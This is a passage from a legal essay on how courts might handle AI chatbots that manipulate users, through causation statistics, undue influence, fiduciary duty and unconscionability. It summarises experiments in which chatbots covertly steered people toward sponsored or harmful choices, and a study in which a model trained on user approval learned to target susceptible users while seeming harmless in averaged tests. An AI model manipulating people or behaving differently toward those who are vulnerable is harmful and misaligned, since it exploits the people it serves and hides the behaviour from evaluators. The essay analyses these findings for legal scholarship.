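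However, AI systems seem to persuade mostly through information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the factual richness of a model's answers mattered more than personalisation or the size of the model, as reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland had similar results. So the assistant in THE BELIEF may well have changed the user's vote by telling her relevant facts. Her lawyer would have to argue that the manipulation lay in the selection of facts, because she could not weigh those that the operator had arranged for her not to see.

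Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot merely listed the sponsored books first, 26.8% of readers chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade readers, 61.2% chose one, and when they told it to persuade without being noticed, 40.7% did. Only 22.3% of readers in the first persuasion group suspected any bias, and 14.6% in the covert one.

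The models seldom lied outright. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this is a correlation and doesn't show that the tactics caused the success. A salesman does much the same when he is lukewarm about the cars he does not want to sell. Persuaded readers seemed to value their choice as much as the others did. Most people in every group took a dollar when offered it instead of the book, but persuaded readers kept the book about as often as the rest. Learning the truth reduced that share by only about five percentage points.

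A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning made no significant difference, and 55.5% of readers still chose a sponsored book. Under the disclosure test, influence that still works after it is explained is not manipulation. This result does not show that the chatbot's influence passes that test, because the label only identified the books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers did not connect the label with the way the chatbot was arguing. A full explanation would have told them about that connection.

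Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) directly compared a manipulative assistant with a neutral one in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people imaginary problems about money or personal life, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants talked to the neutral assistant, which was trying to help them, and others to a manipulative one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. In the personal problems, people moved towards a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. For the money problems, the paper's abstract gives these figures as 62.3% and 35.8%, but its results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%. More than three quarters of the participants in each manipulative group called the assistant helpful.

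A third version of the assistant could also use a set of established psychological tactics, and it did no better. This makes the experiment hard to interpret as evidence about manipulation. The two main assistants differed in both what they recommended and how they recommended it, and people who trust an assistant will often take its bad advice even when it uses no tricks.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to isolating the effect of manipulative techniques. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with tasks on public policy, investment and health supplements. Two groups talked to a version of the model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. For the other, they gave no such instruction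 and told the model not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also argued for one side.

In the policy task, instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies containing a manipulative technique from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the instruction had much less effect on people. On policy, both chatbots outperformed the cards, with no significant difference between the two. On investment, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing a view or getting people to stake their bonus. On health, it reversed more people's preferences, though neither chatbot was significantly better than the cards at getting them to spend money. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. This doesn't show that the appeals were counterproductive, since a model may resort to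 guilt when it is already failing to persuade.

This evidence is limited because a developer was testing its own product, the stakes were a few dollars, and the comparison model also used some manipulative techniques, though fewer. But the result should still worry claimants. If a company can show that an honest chatbot with the same goal would have persuaded just as many people, it can argue that the manipulation made no difference.

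### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Training can also teach a model to manipulate selectively. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a small language model that learned from the approval of simulated users, some of whom approved of answers that were bad for them. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to identify those users from what they had said earlier, and to act harmfully with them and normally with everyone else. This happened even when those users made up just 2% of the total.

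In 2025, a GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew showed a broader form of the problem in a public product. The 2026 experiments show that a model can find such methods without special training. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques in some replies when it was given only a goal and an instruction not to deceive, and the models in the bookshop experiment found without being told that they could disparage competitors. An operator that asks a model to make sales may therefore get manipulation as well. The 2024 result is the most relevant to the user in THE HABIT, because a system that targets a few susceptible people will look harmless in any test that averages over everyone.

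### What the numbers prove about one buyer

A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's wrong. In a civil case, the claimant must prove this is "more likely than not", which English law calls the balance of probabilities and which means a probability above one half.

Suppose a companion app randomly assigns 100 departing users to get a plain goodbye and another 100 to get a manipulative one. After the plain goodbye 20 users buy an upgrade, and after the manipulative one 30 do. (With groups this small the difference could easily be luck, but suppose the figures are exact.) If the manipulative message never puts anyone off, then 20 of the 30 buyers would have bought anyway and 10 bought because of it, but nothing identifies those 10. Each buyer's chance of having been swayed is (30 − 20)/30, or one third, so if all 30 sue separately on this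 evidence, all 30 lose, even though manipulation certainly produced 10 of the sales.

Each buyer could win only if the message more than doubled sales, from 20 to over 40. Lawyers know this rule from cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) gives the example of a patient who took a medicine and then had a side effect that also occurs in some people who don't take it. According to *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), courts have often treated a doubled risk as the threshold for legal responsibility.

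The figure of one third is correct only if the message never deters a purchase. If the message instead irritates 6 of the 20 people who would have bought without it, and they leave, then only 14 of the 30 buyers would have bought anyway. The message swayed the other 16, so the chance that any given buyer was swayed rises to 53%. The experiment would still show 20 sales in the group that didn't see the message and 30 in the group that did.

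In general, if p₁ is the rate of buying with the message and p₀ the rate without it, *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) shows that the probability of causation lies somewhere between

(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ and (1 − p₀)/p₁,

with 0 as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. With rates of 0.3 and 0.2, that is anywhere from one third to certainty. More data would not narrow the range, because nobody receives both goodbyes at the same moment. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) gets as near as one can, by putting each of 120 people through twelve tasks, some with a manipulative chatbot and some with a neutral one. But even then a person meets the two chatbots on different tasks, and may have learned something from the first.

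A ratio below two means only that we cannot be sure the probability that the message made a difference is above one half, as *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out. It does not show that the message probably made no difference. This distinction does little to help a claimant who bears the burden of proof, but it creates an awkward choice for the company. In the study by De Freitas and colleagues, people who read the clingy reply were much readier to quit the app than those who read the neutral one (70 against 46 on a 100-point scale). If the company argues in its defense that its message drove customers away, it implies that the message also swayed more of those who stayed and bought than the ratio alone indicates.

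The same calculation can be done for the real experiments. The last column gives the lowest possible share of choices that the influence caused.

| Experiment | Rate with the influence | Comparison | Rate in the comparison | Minimum share swayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salvi and colleagues, covert persuasion | 40.7% | Chatbot lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | 34% |
| Same | 40.7% | Search page lists sponsored books first | 22.4% | 45% |
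| Same | 40.7% | No promotion of any kind | 20% (by chance) | 51% |
| Salvi and colleagues, persuasion | 61.2% | Chatbot lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | 56% |
| Same | 61.2% | Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 9% |
| Sabour and colleagues, personal problems | 42.3% | Neutral assistant | 12.8% | 70% |
| Sabour and colleagues, money (abstract) | 62.3% | Neutral assistant | 35.8% | 43% |
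| Sabour and colleagues, money (results) | 61.4% | Neutral assistant | 28.3% | 54% |

The probability that the covert chatbot caused a sponsored purchase is above or below one half depending on the comparison, and the right comparison is a legal question. A court has to ask what would have happened if the company had behaved lawfully. If the law forbids steering shoppers at all, the comparison is with no promotion, and the claimant barely proves causation. If paid placement is lawful, he fails to prove it. If the only wrong is hiding the sponsorship, the comparison is with the labelled chatbot, which sold nearly as many sponsored books, so he can prove almost nothing. How a court defines manipulation will therefore decide causation in many cases before anyone considers the evidence about the particular user.

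Another problem is that the claimant was not in the experiment. Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, as ethics rules require, but such people are among the most likely to end up in court. The lonely man in THE PURCHASE may well be easier to sway than the average participant, but he would need evidence of that.

### Ways to close the gap

The thirty buyers look the same in the totals, but chat logs might separate them. One man may have put the upgrade in his basket before he said goodbye, while another wrote "all right, don't be sad, I'll stay" and paid a minute later. The second buyer has a much better than one-in-three case. But a log records the order of events, not the reasons for them. In the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues read, many people answered the bot kindly while still intending to leave, so a kind word before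 a purchase is weaker evidence than it seems. Logs are also least useful where the influence is best hidden. The voter in THE BELIEF never suspected anything, and her log will probably show sensible questions and sensible answers.

The company's own test records could be better evidence than any academic study. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a feature to users at random and keeps the one that performs better. If the app in THE PURCHASE was tuned this way, the records would show the effect on its real customers, and perhaps on customers like the claimant. Results for similar customers could matter a great deal where a system targets susceptible people. For example, say an app has 10,000 users, of whom 200 are very lonely, and 20% of both groups would normally buy. A model learns to influence the lonely users until 80% of them buy, and it does not affect the rest. Total sales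 rise from 2,000 to 2,120, so the chance that a buyer was swayed is at least about 6% across all buyers, but at least 75% among the lonely ones.

A defendant will reply that anyone who divides customers into enough groups will find one in which sales doubled by chance. A claimant can answer this by naming the group before looking at the data, but only if he knows what to look for. The more serious objection is that a company that expects to lose lawsuits over its test records can stop testing, or test without ever trying a plain goodbye. The company and the public would then know less about what the product does to people.

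Courts sometimes fill a gap in proof like this with a presumption. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that shareholders had relied on a company's false public statements, because the share price would reflect the statements and investors trust the price. The company could still try to prove otherwise. Courts of equity can also presume undue influence in some relationships of trust. A court could likewise presume that a user who bought something after receiving a manipulative message did so because of the message.

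But a chatbot's influence has no equivalent of the share price, through which the lie affected every investor, including those who had not read it. In the worked example, the presumption would be wrong for 20 of the 30 buyers, and it would be as hard for the company to prove that a particular buyer was not swayed as it is for him to prove that he was. Making the presumption depend on the size of the effect could reduce these errors. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) proposes a quantitative bright-line rule for web designs that confuse or manipulate users. A natural threshold here would be a doubling, because a presumption that applied only to larger effects would be right more often than wrong.

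A court can also shift the burden of proof when leaving it on the claimant would be unfair. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and a pellet hit his eye. He could not show whose gun it came from, so the Supreme Court of California made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the pellet was not his. A manipulated user can make a similar argument, and add that the company hid the influence and holds all the records. But both hunters were at fault and one of them had certainly caused the injury, whereas a user may have bought an upgrade because he wanted it, which is nobody's fault. Shifting the burden in every such case would be too generous to claimants. It would be easier to defend a rule that shifts the burden only when a company has destroyed its records or cannot explain why it has none. Such a rule would also reduce companies' incentive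 to stop testing.

With proportional awards, a court would not have to identify the ten people who bought because of the manipulation. If each of the 30 buyers spent $60, the court could award each of them a third, or $20. The company would pay $600 in total, the amount it earned from the ten sales it made by manipulation. This is hard to improve on as a deterrent, but it is odd as compensation, because 20 people receive money for a loss they never had and the other 10 get back only a third of theirs. Courts disagree about whether that is acceptable. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligent delay had cut a cancer patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords refused to compensate him for the lost chance. Massachusetts's highest court allowed compensation for lost chances in medical cases in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008).

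The man in THE PURCHASE has an argument that a one-time buyer lacks. Suppose he spent his $4,000 in forty payments of $100, each after a manipulative goodbye, and there is a one-third chance that the goodbye caused any given payment. If the payments are independent, it is virtually certain that the app caused some of them, and the best estimate of his loss is about $1,333. He could then say that he has proved a loss and is only asking the court to estimate its size, which courts routinely do. The company would answer that the payments are not independent, because a man who would have bought the extras anyway would probably have done so all forty times.

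A group claim fits the statistics best. Nobody can say which buyers the message swayed, but the 30 together can prove that the company made ten sales it would not otherwise have made. Public agencies already use this kind of evidence. An earlier draft of Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2019) describes the US Federal Trade Commission's case against a company that had posted cheques to the public. The small print said that cashing a cheque meant subscribing to an internet service. Fewer than 1% of those who cashed one ever used the service, and the court treated this as strong evidence that most of them had not known what they were agreeing to, so it did not need to ask each of them.

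Private claimants have a harder time. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), one man sought the same sum for each of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked. The UK Supreme Court stopped the claim because the data protection statute then in force required proof of damage for each individual. A group also includes people who have no complaint. In the bookshop experiment, most of the readers who had kept their book still wanted it after they learned how the chatbot had steered them. In THE BELIEF, an operator's records might show that its assistant had changed a thousand votes, but there would be no money to share among the voters, and many of them might be content with how they voted. The most aggrieved people would probably be supporters of the other party, who may never have used the assistant.

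## Undue influence

A court can undo a transaction for undue influence even if the price was fair and nobody lied. In some relationships, the court will presume that influence explains the transaction, and the other side has to show otherwise. A chatbot user who could rely on this presumption would avoid much of the statistical difficulty of proving that the chatbot swayed him in particular.

Lord Nicholls gave the leading English account of undue influence in *Royal Bank of Scotland Plc v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), a House of Lords decision on eight appeals, most of them from wives who had pledged their homes for their husbands' business debts. He pointed out that people try to influence one another every day, so a court has to look at the means. It asks "how the intention was produced", a phrase that goes back to 1807, and will not uphold a transaction if it would be unfair to treat the consent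 as an expression of free will. Lord Nicholls thought it impossible to be more precise. Judges have therefore worked for two centuries without the sharp definition that philosophers of manipulation are still looking for, relying mostly on two recurring kinds of situation.

### Pressure

In English law, a claimant can prove actual undue influence by showing that the other person used threats or other improper pressure to get the claimant's agreement. The claimant does not have to show that the deal was a bad one.

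The best-known American example is *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher in California, for homosexual activity, which was then a crime. He had gone about forty hours without sleep when his principal and the district superintendent came to his flat. They told him they were trying to help him, that there was no time to see a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the case if he did not resign at once. He resigned. After a court dismissed the charges, he sued to undo the resignation.

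The California Court of Appeal held that this could be undue influence, though it was neither duress nor fraud. The court looked for a person whose judgment was weak at the time and for excessive pressure from the other side. Signs of excessive pressure include raising the matter at an odd time or place, demanding an immediate answer, dwelling on the consequences of delay, and telling the person that there is no time to seek advice. No single sign is essential, but several together suggest that the pressure was excessive.

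Section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, defines undue influence as "unfair persuasion". The victim must either be under the persuader's domination or have a relationship with the persuader that justifies assuming the persuader will not act against the victim's welfare.

### Trust

Allen (2022) recounts *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the classic English case on trust. A woman with a large inheritance joined an Anglican sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave its Mother Superior money and railway stock. She could not seek outside advice without the Mother Superior's consent. She left in 1879 and sued six years later to get her property back.

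The Court of Appeal found that nobody had put excessive pressure on her. The Mother Superior had not gained personally either, since the gifts supported the sisterhood's religious and charitable work. The judges still presumed undue influence. Lord Justice Cotton explained that courts step in as a matter of public policy, to prevent the abuse of such relationships, whether or not the recipient has done anything wrong. The woman lost because two of the three judges held that she had waited too long to sue after leaving.

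Lord Nicholls restated the presumption in passages that Hill (2025) reproduces in *Undue Influence*. A claimant must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that he had gained some other ascendancy over her, and also that the transaction calls for an explanation. If she shows both, the other side must produce evidence that she acted freely. In a few relationships, such as parent and child, solicitor and client, or doctor and patient, but not husband and wife, courts take the influence for granted and the stronger party cannot dispute it.

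The presumption applies only to transactions that call for an explanation. Without this limit, a child who gave her father a birthday present could demand it back unless he proved that she had wanted to give it. A gift raises suspicion when it is too large to be explained by friendship, charity or the other "ordinary motives on which ordinary men act", as Lord Justice Lindley put it in *Allcard*. The explanation must be stronger the more the transaction disadvantages the person who trusted the other.

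### Rebutting the presumption

*Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), another Court of Appeal decision, gives an idea of what a good explanation requires. Dennis Pritler was a retired teacher in poor health, and a neighbour, Susan Osborn, shopped and cooked for him. From his hospital bed he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money. He had raised the idea several times before, and the trial judge thought he was still capable of deciding. The investments came to £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets, and cashing them in created a tax bill of about £50,000. Mrs Osborn asked whether he was sure, but she did not tell him the total or mention the tax.

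The donor died a few weeks later, and his cousin sued on behalf of the estate. The Court of Appeal set the gift aside because nobody had shown that he made it "only after full, free and informed thought about it". Many apps ask "Are you sure?" before taking a payment, but a company that had to rebut a presumption of undue influence would need to offer much more than that.

Independent advice is the usual way to rebut the presumption of undue influence. According to the Estates Gazette's summary of *Etridge*, the adviser must make sure that the client understands the transaction but does not have to approve of it. Advice is not always enough, because, as Lord Nicholls noted, someone can fully understand what they are doing and still be acting under another's influence. This gives the doctrine an advantage over the disclosure test for manipulation, which would excuse any influence that persists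 after it is explained. A court applying *Etridge* could accept that the man in THE PURCHASE knew exactly why the app was pleading with him and still find that he did not act freely.

### When the other party is innocent

A transaction may also involve a third party, such as a lender, who exerted no undue influence. Catherine Waller-Edwards owned her home outright and had £150,000 in savings when, at a vulnerable time, she began a relationship with a builder, Nicholas Bishop. He persuaded her to exchange her home and savings for a house he was building, and the couple later borrowed £384,000 against it. As far as the bank knew, most of the loan was for their joint purposes, but £39,500, about a tenth, would pay off Bishop's car loan and credit card. The trial judge found that she had acted under Bishop's undue influence. When the couple fell into arrears and the bank tried to repossess the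 house, the courts had to decide whether Bishop's conduct affected the bank's rights.

English law requires banks to take a fairly cheap precaution to protect people who guarantee a partner's debts for nothing in return. The bank must write to the guarantor directly and obtain confirmation from the guarantor's solicitor that he has explained the risks. The bank does not have to investigate the relationship, but it cannot ignore obvious signs of abuse. If it skips the precaution and undue influence later comes to light, the guarantor can escape the guarantee, even if the bank acted honestly.

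In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that a bank must take the precaution whenever a more than trivial part of a couple's loan goes to pay the debts of one of them. Three lower courts had held that the precaution was unnecessary for Waller-Edwards because the loan taken as a whole was an ordinary joint loan. The Supreme Court preferred a clear rule because bank staff can follow it without weighing the facts of each relationship.

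Swadling, Stevens and Hoyle (2025) debated the judgment by email on the day it was given, in *UKSC on undue influence*. Stevens thought the solicitor's advice was pointless in true cases of undue influence. A wife who is dominated by her husband probably knows that the guarantee is a bad deal and signs it anyway, and a brief conversation will not change that. Hoyle replied that some people are merely naive, and that a timely warning from an outsider can make them see the risk. Both kinds of people use chatbots. The voter in THE BELIEF trusts her assistant because she has no reason not to, and a warning might well be enough for her. The man in THE PURCHASE is closer to the wife Stevens describes.

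The rules on innocent parties matter for AI because the company that runs a chatbot often isn't the one that sells the product. If an assistant talks a user into buying a sponsored holiday, the contract is with the travel firm. The banks' precaution would not help the user, because it protects guarantors who get no apparent benefit from the deal, and the user gets a holiday. In *Robert Jewkes v Samuel Watson & Ors* (2025), the High Court, summarising a leading textbook, listed the lack of apparent benefit among the features such a case needs, along with a non-commercial relationship between the guarantor and the debtor.

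However, the buyer can also undo the contract if the influencer was the seller's agent or if the seller knew of the influence. A travel firm that paid for the steering would have trouble arguing that neither applied. Section 177 leads to much the same result, since it protects the seller only if it acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the influence, and gave value or relied on the deal. A firm that simply received a booking, and had no arrangement with the chatbot's operator, would keep the sale.

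### What the doctrine protects

Lawyers agree on most of these rules but not on their purpose. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin focus on the claimant, who depended on the other person so heavily that her consent was impaired. In their view, the other person need not have behaved badly. Rick Bigwood focuses on the defendant, who exploited her. *The elderly and undue influence inter vivos* (2003) cites both sides, along with Steve Hedley, who doubts that they can be separated because undue influence is a judgment on the whole relationship. Mindy Chen-Wishart argues that courts are upholding the norms of relationships in which one person has influence over another. In her view, people in a position of trust have to look after those who trust them, and the wrong is failing to do so.

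If the doctrine protects consent, the injury is making a decision that was not really one's own. This view is the most promising for chatbot users because it does not require intent. But it would also let a user undo purchases from a company that had done nothing wrong, if he had become heavily dependent on its tax-filing assistant.

If the doctrine forbids exploitation, the injury is that the customer was used. A company that tested farewell messages on lonely customers and kept the most profitable one looks like an exploiter. The case is harder if the company's system learned to do this without anyone noticing, and a court would need some way to decide what the company knew. Claims of unconscionable dealing face the same difficulty.

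If the injury depends on the norms of the relationship, it is a betrayal of trust. A friend who threatened to break down whenever you tried to leave, and then charged you for staying, would violate the norms of friendship. The norms for a companion app are less clear, because the app is openly a business and people have not had long to work out what they may expect of it.

The cases do not fit neatly with either of the first two views. Courts presumed undue influence in *Allcard* and *Hammond* without finding that the recipient meant to exploit anyone. But Lord Nicholls said that undue influence has "a connotation of impropriety" and means that someone has misused their influence. Chen-Wishart's view accommodates both fairly well. Mrs Osborn may not have schemed to get Mr Pritler's money, but a person he relied on so heavily should have made sure that he knew what he was giving away. Applied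 to AI, this view would make a company answerable for failing to protect users who depended on its product, even if it never planned to take advantage of them.

### Whose influence, and whose trust

*The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (Paterson and Bant, 2026) addresses the problem that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between human beings. An AI system is not sentient, and it pursues purposes that people have set for it. It cannot put its own interests ahead of the user's, as a greedy guardian can, and it does not keep any money gained through the influence.

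Any of the companies involved may therefore hold the influence, and there may be several. *AI Agents are not ready* observes that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so no single party owes loyalty in the way a human agent does. This is a serious problem for designing a general duty, but less serious for a claim of undue influence, because the claimant starts from a particular transaction and sues whoever received the benefit. The court then only has to decide whether that company is answerable for the influence.

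A chatbot's operator, also called the deployer, should usually be answerable for the chatbot's undue influence. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Bowen said that equity restrains a person who "exercises or enjoys" a dominant religious influence from benefiting by it, unless the giver had a proper opportunity for outside advice. A company can enjoy an influence that its product exercises. The model's developer is more remote, and would have nothing to give back unless some of the user's money reached it. A sponsor is answerable if it paid for the influence or knew about it.

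It is more doubtful whether trust in software can count. The company can argue that people rely on a chatbot as they rely on a satnav, and that nobody has a relationship of confidence with a satnav. It can add that many users of companion apps are fond of the character but indifferent to the company, or even suspicious of it.

Lord Nicholls refused to limit undue influence to a list of relationships. The test is whether one party placed enough trust in the other, and he also mentioned reliance, dependence and vulnerability as possible signs. The company writes the AI character's personality, decides when it asks for money and collects the payment, so it would be strange to disregard a user's trust in the character because the character does not exist. Loneliness alone would probably not raise the presumption of undue influence, just as courts traditionally did not give claimants special status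 for being elderly.

The doctrine is weaker against a chatbot that the user has only just started using. Faraoni, in *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques*, asks whether a contract is valid in English law if someone signed it because an AI system had identified and exploited weaknesses in how they make decisions. The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulation of this kind but does not apply in England, and people may sign such contracts even where a prohibition exists. A human swindler often needs months to win a victim's confidence, but an AI system with enough data might find the victim's weak point in one conversation, without a relationship of trust or any pressure the victim would recognise. The readers in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, for example, had no history with the chatbot and mostly did not notice it steering them. A court could still rely on Lord Nicholls's remark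 that the doctrine extends to the exploitation of vulnerable people, but this would be a new application of the doctrine.

### The three cases

The claim in THE PURCHASE is good. Several of the signs in *Odorizzi* are present, since the app made its appeals just as the user was trying to leave, dwelt on what would happen if he left, and did so when he had nobody else to consult. He can also rely on the presumption of undue influence, even though he trusted the app with his feelings and not his finances. Lord Nicholls's usual formula refers to trust in managing financial affairs, but in *Allcard* a woman's spiritual trust in her Mother Superior was enough to raise the presumption.

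It is harder to say whether the transaction calls for an explanation. The user spent $4,000 over six months, perhaps in forty payments of $100, and any one of them looks like an ordinary purchase. The company will compare them to the birthday presents that Lord Nicholls wanted to protect. A court that considered the payments together would not see them as ordinary purchases, especially if the user was poor, and it would be artificial to ignore the total when the same app had prompted all forty. The user's enjoyment of the extras might explain the payments, but the company would need evidence that he in particular enjoyed them.

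If he wins, the company returns the money and he gives up the extras. He can't give back some of them, such as conversations he has already had, but this need not defeat the claim. In *O'Sullivan v Management Agency and Music Ltd* (1985), the Court of Appeal set aside a young singer's management contracts even though both sides had already performed them. It made the managers account for their profits, less a reasonable allowance for their work. The company behind a companion app could similarly keep some of the money for what it provided. The user should sue promptly once he is free of the app, because delay defeated the claim in *Allcard*.

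The voter in THE BELIEF has no transaction to undo. A court can't rescind a vote, and under a secret ballot nobody could identify hers. Smakman lists "undue influence on public opinion" among the harms in the Ada Lovelace Institute's similar scenario, but in the everyday sense of the phrase. If the voter pays for the assistant, she might recover a month's subscription. If the assistant had instead persuaded her to donate to the party, a court could order the party to return the donation, at least if it knew about the tuning.

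The user in THE HABIT is no better off. He accepted the terms of service before the system had any influence over him, and cancelling that contract would not return his 300 hours. Where equity has helped people who lost no money, it has mostly returned their property, and neither user gave any up.

### Companies as fiduciaries

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, is legally bound to put another person's interests first. If the company behind a chatbot were a fiduciary, it could wrong its users without entering into any transaction with them. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* traces this idea to the Canadian scholar Ian Kerr, who argued in 2001 that some online services already had a fiduciary relationship with their users. Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain later proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", but the proposal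 never took hold in law.

*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks 2026) argues that the attempt to treat platforms as fiduciaries failed because platforms had no defined purpose, and users neither really delegated anything to them nor became vulnerable by trusting them. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages the features that platforms lacked. To decide whether a deployer is a fiduciary, a court would look at how it marketed and designed the system, what the system told users about itself, and how users relied on it. A chatbot could therefore create a fiduciary duty through what it says. If it tells a user that it is looking out for her financial future, the deployer may be legally required to do so.

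The deployer would owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, limited to what the system had undertaken to do. The duty of loyalty would bar the deployer from taking kickbacks or exploiting emotional reliance. Marks adds that companies should not be able to disclaim these duties in standard terms, and that courts can begin applying them without new legislation.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, also want a duty of loyalty, but they doubt that judges will create one. Agency law, they say, requires the person being served to have direct control over what the agent does, and users do not have that control over developers or deployers. They propose that Congress impose the duty, beginning with sectors such as health and finance, and only where an AI agent acts for a user with delegated authority. The duty would therefore not cover a companion app that only talks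 to its users.

Their argument is a good reason not to base the duty on agency, but it doesn't refute Marks's, because courts hold that doctors owe patients special duties of trust even though a patient has no control over how a surgeon operates. A bigger obstacle for Marks is that courts have been wary of finding fiduciary duties in ordinary commercial dealings, and selling app subscriptions is a very ordinary one.

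Enforcement would be difficult under either proposal. Kolt (2026) warns that the usual ways of keeping agents loyal, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at great speed and scale. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would make loyalty a principle of design as well as law. This might help, since a company that has trained a system to be disloyal will struggle to make it loyal through supervision afterwards.

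### Money without a transaction

Fiduciary law is attractive to victims of manipulation because a breach does not depend on loss. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who uses a client's information to trade shares, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client is no worse off. Disloyalty resembles battery in this respect, and it is the closest existing law comes to a wrong of manipulation that is actionable per se. But fiduciary law protects only people to whom someone already owes loyalty.

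Fiduciaries may also have to hand over what they gained. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), an adviser to the buyers of a hotel had secretly taken a €10 million commission from the seller, and the UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the buyers. They did not have to prove that it had changed the advice. The same rule would spare many users of sponsored chatbots from having to prove causation. If a chatbot's operator owed its users loyalty and secretly took commissions on book sales, it would have to give up those commissions, even on sales to users who would have bought the same book anyway.

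For THE BELIEF and THE HABIT, the sums are likely to be tiny. Suppose a party paid the operator $500,000 to tune an assistant with two million users. The voter's share would be 25 cents. If the operator acted out of conviction, without payment, there would be no profit to hand over. If the company in THE HABIT earned ten cents from each hour of chat, the user's 300 hours would be worth $30. Genasci Smith and colleagues make the same point about private lawsuits in general, since users cannot see most breaches and each would typically lose little. A claim on behalf of all users could still take the whole $500,000 from the operator, which would be a useful deterrent even if it did little for the voter.

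Equitable compensation is money awarded to restore what the claimant lost. In *Hart & anr v Burbidge & ors* (2013), the High Court found undue influence by a daughter over her mother. Although neither the daughter nor her husband had consciously done wrong, both had to restore the mother's estate to the position it would have been in without the transactions. Equitable compensation would help the man in THE PURCHASE if reversing his payments proved impractical. It would not help the other two unless a court treated the loss of free choice as a loss in its own right.

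It's also uncertain whether either company would be a fiduciary. Marks describes a spectrum from systems sold in a fiduciary's role to systems that users treat as authorities even though they were never presented that way. A general-purpose assistant that someone asks about an election could be close to the second end, unless the operator had advertised it as impartial. In THE HABIT, the company knew that it was training the system for engagement, which is a conflict of interest if it owed the user loyalty. But a café owner also wants customers to stay longer than they planned, and a court would have to explain why the chatbot was different. The difference might be emotional reliance, if the user could show that he had come to depend on the system and had not just found it entertaining.

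A court can also order a fiduciary to stop. An order requiring the operator to remove the tuning and tell its users about it would be worth more to the voter than 25 cents, if she found out before the election.

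## Unconscionable dealing, and whose knowledge counts

A user who never came to trust a chatbot may still be able to claim that the company took unfair advantage of him. Courts treat this as a claim of unconscionability, and they assess it in two main ways. American courts look for both an unfair process and unfair terms. Australian courts ask whether the stronger party knew of a serious weakness in the other and exploited it, even if the terms were fair. The Australian approach suits manipulation better, but it depends on what the company knew. If software handled the whole conversation, perhaps no employee knew anything about this particular customer.

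### Unfair process and unfair terms

The best-known American case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Ora Lee Williams was raising seven children in Washington, D.C., on a government stipend of $218 a month. Over about five years she bought $1,800 worth of goods on instalments from a furniture store. An obscure clause spread each payment across everything she had bought, so that she would own none of it until she had paid for all of it. She had paid $1,400 when she fell behind on a stereo, and the store tried to take everything back. The federal appeals court in Washington told the trial court to decide whether the contract was unconscionable, which it said generally means that one party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other.

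Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales of goods that most states have adopted, similarly lets judges refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, strike out the offending clause or limit its effect. The section does not define unconscionability or require the seller to have known of any weakness in the buyer.

The user in THE PURCHASE has a good argument about process, because the app played on his fear just as he was trying to leave. His argument about the terms is harder to make, because he paid the same prices as everyone else. Courts do occasionally find a price unconscionable. In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a New York court let a couple on welfare stop paying for a $900 freezer that was worth at most $300. The court could compare the freezer's price with its market value, but there is no similar benchmark for a new voice for an imaginary friend.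 Some states, including California, use a sliding scale on which a very unfair process can make up for terms that are only slightly unfair, but even there the terms must be unfair to some degree.

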